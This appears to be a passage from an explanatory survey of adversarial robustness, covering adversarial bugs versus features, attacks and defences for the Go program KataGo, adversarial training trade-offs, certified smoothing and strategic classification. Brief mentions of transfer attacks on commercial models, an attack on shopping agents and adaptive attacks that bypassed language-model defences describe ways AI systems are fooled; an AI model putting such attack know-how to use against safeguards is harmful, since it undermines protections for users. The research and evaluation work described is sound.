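Crawford and colleagues call an input of this sort an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot in one set of weights. To find out how often ordinary attacks produce bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They then measured how far an attack moved this average:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between real images of the two classes}}$$

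Here $\tilde f$ is the copies' average output, $x_{\text{src}}$ the original image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a dog image altered to pass as a frog scores 1, the copies' average output changes as much as it would for a real frog. If it scores close to 0, their output barely changes, and the attack exploits a bug.

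The share of bugs depends heavily on the budget and on the cutoff for calling an attack a bug. The table covers successful attacks on an ordinary network, with budgets given per pixel on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
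| 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, bugs make up between a quarter and two thirds of the successes, but few attacks succeed. At a budget of 8, almost none of the successes are bugs. Crawford and colleagues infer that finding a bug often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature, and that gradient steps tend to reverse features once the budget is large enough. They found a similar pattern with photographs of house numbers. They also think that bugs and features lie on a continuous scale, so any cut-off between them is somewhat arbitrary.

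I'd be more doubtful about two separate weaknesses if the only evidence were a score.

But one training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, affects only one of them. It trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights shift slightly. It reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at a budget of 3. The average change needed to reverse the network's features stayed at 0.013 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

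In Crawford and colleagues' version of the filtering experiment, the network trained on filtered pictures had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a budget of 8, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that budget scored below 0.10 on the same measure, so most of them used non-robust features, which the filtering was supposed to have removed. That makes such a gap weaker evidence for other researchers' conclusion that robust features alone don't make a network robust. The filtering experiment still shows that the training data matter, but it didn't separate the two kinds of feature as cleanly as it first seemed to.

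In the same dispute, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

### What transfer reveals

If an attack reverses a pattern that really predicts the label, it should also fool other networks that have learned the pattern. If it instead uses a fault specific to one set of weights, it should fail even on the same network retrained from a different random start.

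Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the pictures with shifted labels, which had been altered using a network called ResNet-50. They also looked at how often attacks on ResNet-50 fooled the same designs after ordinary training. The designs that learned most from the altered pictures were also the ones fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, but we would expect this result if transfer depends on shared features.

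Crawford and colleagues' score can't separately test the distinction, because it classifies attacks as bugs based on transfer. They also checked the distinction by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

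The medical attacks by Finlayson and colleagues came close to the same test, because their substitute model had the same design as the target. Almost every attack carried over to the retina classifier, but fewer carried over to the skin classifier. Some of the skin attacks may have relied on faults in the substitute, but modest differences in the features the two networks learned could also explain why fewer carried over.

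An outsider who can't copy a system can make little use of its bugs and has to rely on features the system shares with a substitute model. The transfer attacks on GPT-6 Astra and other commercial models suggest that such shared features are still common in 2026. But models share them to different degrees. The attack on shopping agents worked twice as often on a CLIP image encoder as on an encoder of another design.

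### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether stronger systems outgrow this weakness, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and users choose how much it searches, measured in visits per move.

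KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

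A newly trained adversary used a different attack. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. In 50 games at each setting, the adversary still won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

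The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough that one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players have used the method to beat several other Go programs.

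### Defences that held until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The new networks did well against the original adversary, but not against retrained ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
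|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in practice, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Ring positions in practice, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in practice, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
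| The same | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

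In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train that KataGo, still won most games at 512 visits by using another kind of ring. People would find these rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one kind did not carry over well to the next.

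KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network caused the weakness. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and might determine whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't work this way. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

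The defences did make attacks take more computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough varied attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The team's tests appear to be the latest on this question. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% as its example of an attack on a Go program, so it remains unclear how KataGo's newest networks would fare.

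### Which explanation fits which cases

Non-robust features best explain the attacks that carry over to unfamiliar models, and most attacks on ordinary image classifiers once the attacker can change each pixel by a few intensity levels. In these cases the network has learned to predict its labels well, but its developer used accuracy on unaltered pictures as a proxy for whether the network bases its decisions on what a doctor or a driver could see. More data of the same sort would only confirm that the non-robust features predict the label. The number of books in an applicant's home is the same kind of feature, because it predicts schooling and costs little to change.

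Bugs are mismatches between the labels and what one network learned from them, and another training run would produce them in different places. They matter most when an attacker has a copy of the model and needs to keep the changes extremely small. Randomly cropping and flipping the input image undoes many of these attacks, but an attacker who expects this can look for a change that survives it, as the designers of adversarial patches do.

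The Go programs fit neither explanation neatly. Programs from different developers share the ring weakness, so it can't be a fault in one set of weights, and the attacker wins through a long series of legal moves rather than a tiny change to an input. KataGo's training rewarded winning against itself, as a proxy for winning against anyone. The adversary steers the game into positions where the judgement KataGo learned from self-play no longer works. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, caused deliberately. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had already been trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

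## Can a model be made to resist small changes, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Developers can make an image classifier much harder to fool by attacking it throughout its training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this can raise a network's accuracy under attack from zero to about 50%. The network then makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable.

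### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause by a permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker looks for the maximum inside the brackets, which projected gradient descent finds approximately, and the developer looks for the minimum outside them. If the developer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

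The computer alternates between the two problems. It takes a small batch of training photographs and attacks each one using the network's current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch. It has to compute new attacks for each batch because a change that fooled the network with its old weights may not fool it with the new ones.

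Adversarial training takes a lot of computing because each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used ten attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10, which makes about eleven passes instead of one. They put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, saved between 8% and 25% of the computing by training networks in the ordinary way first and switching to adversarial training later.

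The network also has to be larger. A robust classifier's boundary must separate the training photographs along with every permitted alteration of them, which can require a much more complicated shape than separating the photographs alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks couldn't learn such a boundary reliably.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how the loss of accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.20% of unaltered photographs correctly. The table lists budgets on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, with the same budget for training and attack.

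| Budget | Ordinary network, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At a budget of 8, the robust network makes 2.6 times as many mistakes on normal photographs as the ordinary one. It loses 12.6 points of accuracy on normal photographs and gains 41.9 points on altered ones, so if the owner counts every mistake equally, it is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 23% of the inputs. An owner who fears a successful attack far more than an ordinary mistake would choose it at a much lower share. In a loan system, though, the extra mistakes could include turning away people who would have repaid.

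Training on an even mix of normal and altered photographs still trades robust accuracy for standard accuracy. At a budget of 8, it raised standard accuracy by about five points, to 84.72%, and lowered robust accuracy by about four, to 37.56%.

The loss is smaller on easier tasks. For handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, standard accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 97.37%. When Tsipras and colleagues had few images of digits to train on, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, apparently because the altered copies worked like extra data. The benefit disappeared as they added more real examples.

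Adversarial training also changes what an attack looks like. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, allowing much larger changes to each image than usual, the results looked like noisy versions of the original. The same attack on a robust network often produced an image that people could recognise as a different class.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification problem in which they could prove that it had to occur. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is right with probability $p$, and the other $d$ features each carry a faint trace of the label in a lot of noise:

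$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

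Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. This shifts the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A rule that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

No rule can combine the advantages of both. Call the +1 class cats and the −1 class dogs. The attack gives a cat's weak features the same distribution as an unaltered dog's. An attacked cat whose first feature correctly indicates a cat therefore looks just like an unaltered dog whose first feature wrongly indicates a cat. Any rule must give the two the same label, so it misclassifies one of them.

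Let $e_r$ be a rule's error rate on unaltered animals whose first feature is right, and $e_w$ its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Its total error without an attack is

$$e = p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_w$$

Under the attack, the rule is correct exactly where it would have made a mistake on the matching unaltered animal, so its accuracy is

$$p\,e_w + (1-p)\,e_r$$

For a given total error, this is highest when all the mistakes fall on animals whose first feature is wrong. Then $e_r$ is zero and $e_w$ is $e/(1-p)$, which gives the bound:

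$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p$ at 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19 times the standard error rate. A rule with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Lowering standard accuracy to 95% raises the limit to 95%, which the rule that uses only the first feature achieves.

More training data would not help, because the bound applies even to a rule chosen with full knowledge of the problem. A robust model loses accuracy because it ignores features that are informative but fragile. A school that stopped counting the books in applicants' homes would lose accuracy for the same reason.

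Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. In a linear classifier, a pixel helps against an attacker only if its correlation with the label is roughly as large as the attacker's budget. The ordinary classifier used even very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a cut-off. An ordinary classifier limited to a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

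### Weighting the two kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues turned the choice between accuracy and robustness into a setting that the developer controls. They split the robust error, meaning the share of inputs that a model gets wrong under the worst permitted change, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right at first but can get wrong after a permitted change, because those inputs lie close to its decision boundary. Tsipras and colleagues' robust network, at a budget of 8, has a robust error of 58.1%, made up of a natural error of 20.4% and a boundary error of 37.6%.

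Accuracy and robustness can conflict, as an extreme example shows. Suppose inputs lie on a line between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two values in strips as narrow as the largest change an attacker can make. A rule that follows the strips is perfectly accurate without an attack, but the attacker can always move an input into the next strip, so the rule's robust accuracy is zero. A rule that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

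Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the network's output on the altered version differs from its output $f(x)$ on the original, whether or not either output is correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The table shows how one CIFAR-10 network changed with the weight, at a budget of about 8.

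| Weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Each point of robust accuracy gained lowers standard accuracy only slightly at first, but by much more later. Raising the weight on robustness from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 1.2 points.

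Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network, with the same design as Mądry and colleagues' network, and tested both methods with the same 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% standard accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61% with a weight of 6, and 88.64% and 49.14% with a weight of 1. The second result is slightly better than Mądry and colleagues' on both measures, so at least a little of the accuracy lost in the earlier training was avoidable.

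### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the rest of the loss is avoidable too, at least on the standard collections of images. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues the two classes overlap, because normally distributed features have no outer limit. Suppose instead that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Then one simple rule is always right, even when an attacker can make any change smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class:

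$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \text{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible inputs in class $i$. An altered cat is less than $r$ away from the original cat. Since the original was at least $2r$ from every dog, the altered one is still more than $r$ from every dog, so the rule classifies it as a cat.

Yang and colleagues tested whether real images meet this condition by measuring the distance from each image to the closest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

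| Images | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances in every row are more than twice the budget, although Yang and colleagues first had to remove a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. They concluded that an accurate and robust classifier should exist for these images, but that current training methods do not produce it.

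In their experiments, the most robust methods, including adversarial training and TRADES, did far better on the training images than on new ones. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one part. For TRADES and one other method, this narrowed the gap and raised both standard and robust accuracy on new images.

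The distances are weaker evidence than they look, because two CIFAR-10 photographs count as far enough apart if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by 0.062. Unrelated pictures nearly always pass that test, even when it is hard to tell what they show. The rule in the proof also requires every possible cat picture, which no developer has. Yang and colleagues built demonstration networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the collections, so a neural network can represent such a rule, but how to train one to do so remains an open problem.

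Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists for some dataset, the best current networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile patterns, the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues later demonstrated. Robust training stops a network from using those patterns, so its accuracy falls until it learns better ones. Both proofs are correct, and the dispute is about whose assumptions describe real tasks. The loss should shrink as data and training improve if Yang and colleagues are right, but some of it will remain if real tasks resemble the artificial one in Tsipras and colleagues' proof.

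### More data and better training

The evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data causes at least part of the loss in accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ludwig Schmidt and others that, in another artificial problem, learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one. With unlimited data, that problem has no trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new inputs, and it emphasizes the amount of training data.

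Extra photographs are easy to collect but expensive to label. TRADES can use unlabelled ones because its second term only compares the network's outputs with each other. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a related method called robust self-training. An ordinary, accurate network labels the extra photographs. A second network then learns to give the same answers, and to keep them stable when an attacker alters the photographs. Robust self-training was the other method that improved when Yang and colleagues added dropout.

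Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. At a budget of 8, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% in 2017 and Zhang and colleagues 57% in 2019. In 2026, an adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues used only for comparison reached 61.6%, so the best current networks may do better. The three tests didn't use identical attacks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes this kind of robustness as "largely unsolved", although it is about the simplest version of the problem that researchers study.

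### Defences tested against the wrong attacker

Any figure for robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.61% robust accuracy for their TRADES network under projected gradient descent, but 81.24% under a well-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. An attack can miss harmful changes that exist, so such a test may overstate a model's robustness but can't understate it.

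Many published defences looked strong because the attacks used to test them missed harmful changes that still existed. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing it to the network. A very small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and fails, and the developer reports a high robust accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can still find harmful changes by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by searching on a substitute model.

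Carlini and Wagner, working with Anish Athalye, examined defences with hidden or misleading gradients in 2018. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven defences from a single conference that year relied on such gradients. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that Athalye's team attacked, with robust accuracies between 0% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt some older defences that use an extra training term. Two of these kept standard accuracy at about 95% but had robust accuracies of 0.15% and 0% under an ordinary 20-step attack, so a defence that seems to preserve accuracy may not work.

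Researchers now test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works, including its paper and code. The evaluator looks for the step that made earlier attacks fail and builds an attack that gets around it. The robust accuracy to report is the model's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

An attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, so a full-access attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The TRADES network trained with a weight of 1 passed this check, with a robust accuracy of about 49% under full access and 70% under the stronger of two transfer attacks. Tsipras and colleagues found that following a robust network's gradient changes a picture in ways people can recognise, which is another sign that adversarial training doesn't just hide the gradient.

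Even so, Rando and colleagues complain that many evaluations still lack rigour. The Go programs had the same problem, since their defences worked mainly against the attacks their developers had prepared for. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences for language models. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

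### A guarantee from random noise

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no change within a stated distance can alter the decision. Exact proofs are possible only for fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a guarantee for networks of any size by building a new classifier $g$ around an existing one, $f$. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, asks $f$ to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

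$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. If $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change shorter than $R$ can alter the result:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

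The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies get one answer and the other 10% all get a second. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.64. If 99% of the copies agreed, $R$ would be 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the move is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, all of the wrong answers lie on the side that the attacker moves towards. With two possible answers, the share of copies that get the original answer after a move of length $d$ is then still

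$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to about 75%, which isn't enough to change the result. The share could fall to 50% only with a move of at least 0.64. The argument requires no assumptions about $f$, so it holds for a network of any design.

The computer has to estimate the probabilities because it can't calculate them exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a cautious estimate of $p_A$, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Even if the model gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius that can be certified is slightly less than four times the noise level.

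A prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it gave no answer for only 1%. An attacker may be able to make the vote close on purpose so that the system gives no answer.

Certification also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained $f$ to recognise noisy images, but heavy noise destroys some of the detail that separates one class from another. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs that the classifier got right and certified to at least the stated radius.

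| Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are smaller than they may seem. Each is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 levels out of 255 to a thousand values. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Changing every value by 8 levels takes a radius of about 12, four times the largest in the table.

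*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still calls randomised smoothing the state of the art for certifying images under this measure of distance. It also describes a later variant, denoised smoothing, that avoids training the classifier from scratch.

The certificate shows only that a decision stays the same within the radius, not that the decision is correct. It also doesn't cover large changes to a few inputs. An adversarial patch on a camera lens can easily exceed the radius, and so can a change to one important fact in a loan application.

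## What happens when the people being judged adapt to the rule?

When a lender publishes its rule, applicants just below the line have a reason to change their features, and many of those who can do so easily will. The lender then accepts people it would have rejected on their original features. If it can predict who will change, and by how much, it can publish a stricter rule to compensate. How well this works depends on how much money or effort the changes take and on whether people respond as the theory predicts.

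### The published rule and the best response

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the institution, which publishes a classifier $f$ that labels each set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant stands for the whole population of applicants. An applicant with features $x$ sees $f$ and either keeps those features or changes them to $\Delta(x)$, at a manipulation cost of $c(x, \Delta(x))$. Jury then applies $f$ to the resulting features.

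Jury's payoff is the share of applicants it judges correctly:

$$\Pr_{x}\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the correct decision for someone whose original features are $x$. Changing those features never changes the correct decision, so the game leaves out real improvement, such as a student who becomes better qualified by reading the books they buy.

Contestant's payoff is the average decision minus the average cost:

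$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))\right]$$

The best response for each applicant is the move that makes this difference as large as possible:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \left[f(y) - c(x, y)\right]$$

An applicant gains 2 by going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1). Applicants whom the rule already accepts don't change their features. The others look for the accepted features that take the least effort to reach, and change to them if that effort, measured on the same scale, is less than 2.

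Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. Going first helps Jury, because it can work out how applicants would respond to each possible rule and then publish the one that would be most accurate after they respond. Hardt and colleagues call that rule's accuracy the strategic maximum.

When a rule uses several features, the best response also depends on how the costs add up. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) work this out for linear rules in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. Suppose a rule gives two features weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and raising them by one unit costs 3 and 1 respectively. If costs are proportional to the change, an extra point of score costs 3 / 0.6 = 5 through the first feature and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 through the second, so the applicant changes only the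 second. If costs instead grow with the square of the change, the applicant does best to change both features, each in proportion to its weight divided by its cost, so the second changes twice as much as the first.

### A lender with a cut-off of 50

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, every score is equally common, and an applicant's chance of repaying is the score divided by 100. Adding a point costs an applicant 0.1, and being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2, so applicants will add up to 20 points to get accepted.

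If everyone is honest, the best cut-off is 50, because it accepts exactly the people who are more likely to repay than default. On average, those above it repay 75% of the time and those below would default 75% of the time, so the lender judges 75% of applicants correctly.

Once people game the rule, everyone who started above 30 passes. The lender now accepts 70% of applicants, of whom 65% repay, and rejects 30%, of whom 85% would have defaulted. Its accuracy falls to

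$$0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.71$$

The loss comes entirely from people who started between 30 and 50. They make up a fifth of all applicants, and only 40% of them repay.

If the lender publishes a cut-off of 70 instead, everyone who started above 50 passes and accuracy returns to 75%. Everyone who started between 50 and 70 now has an inflated score of exactly 70. The lender can't tell these people apart, but it wants to accept all of them anyway. However, they now have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to get an approval that they used to get without doing so.

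For any lowest passing original score $t$, the accuracy is

$$0.75 - \left(\frac{t}{100} - 0.5\right)^2$$

| Published cut-off | Points people will add | Lowest original score that passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 50 | 75% |
| 50 | Up to 20 | 30 | 71% |
| 70 | Up to 20 | 50 | 75% |
| 70 | None | 70 | 71% |

The last row shows that a lender unsure how people will behave risks losing as much accuracy by guarding against gaming that doesn't happen as by ignoring gaming that does.

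The cut-off of 70 works perfectly only because everyone can add the same number of points. Suppose that half of the applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points and the other half won't raise theirs at all. The best single cut-off is then 60, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second, and accuracy is only 74%.

### When one threshold is enough

The lender has just one score to worry about. A college that looks at books, grades and certificates could publish many complicated rules, and working out the response to every one of them would be hopeless. Hardt and colleagues found a class of costs for which it doesn't have to. They call a cost function separable if it has the form

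$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

In the simplest case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same function, which assigns a value to every possible set of features. Moving to a set with a higher value costs the difference between the two values, and moving to a set with a lower value costs nothing. For example, a household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the 50 additional books.

With costs like these, the only thing that matters about a rule is the price of the cheapest features it accepts. A rejected applicant has no reason to aim for anything dearer, so an applicant gets in exactly when

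$$c_1(x) > \min_{y:\, f(y)=1} c_2(y) - 2$$

For example, suppose a book costs 0.01 and a music certificate costs 1.5. A college accepts any family that has either a certificate and 150 books, which cost 3 in total, or 500 books and no certificate, which cost 5. Every family whose original features are worth more than 1 will then get in. A family with 120 books and no certificate, for instance, gets in by spending 1.8 on a certificate and 30 more books. The college would admit exactly the same families if it added up the price of each family's features and accepted any total of at least 3.

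Jury can therefore ignore every rule except a single threshold on price. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes a sample of applicants with honest features and known correct decisions. It counts the mistakes each useful threshold would make after everyone has responded, and publishes the threshold with the fewest. With 1,000 examples, it needs to compare at most 1,001 thresholds. This works however complicated the correct decisions are, even if no efficient algorithm could have learned them from honest applicants, because after gaming, Jury can distinguish applicants only by price.

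The algorithm comes close to the strategic maximum, the best accuracy any rule can achieve once people adapt to it, but that maximum may be low. If how hard it is for people to change their features is unrelated to merit, the best threshold is no better than accepting everybody or rejecting everybody. A school that admits students based on the number of books at home has this problem, because every family can afford to buy them.

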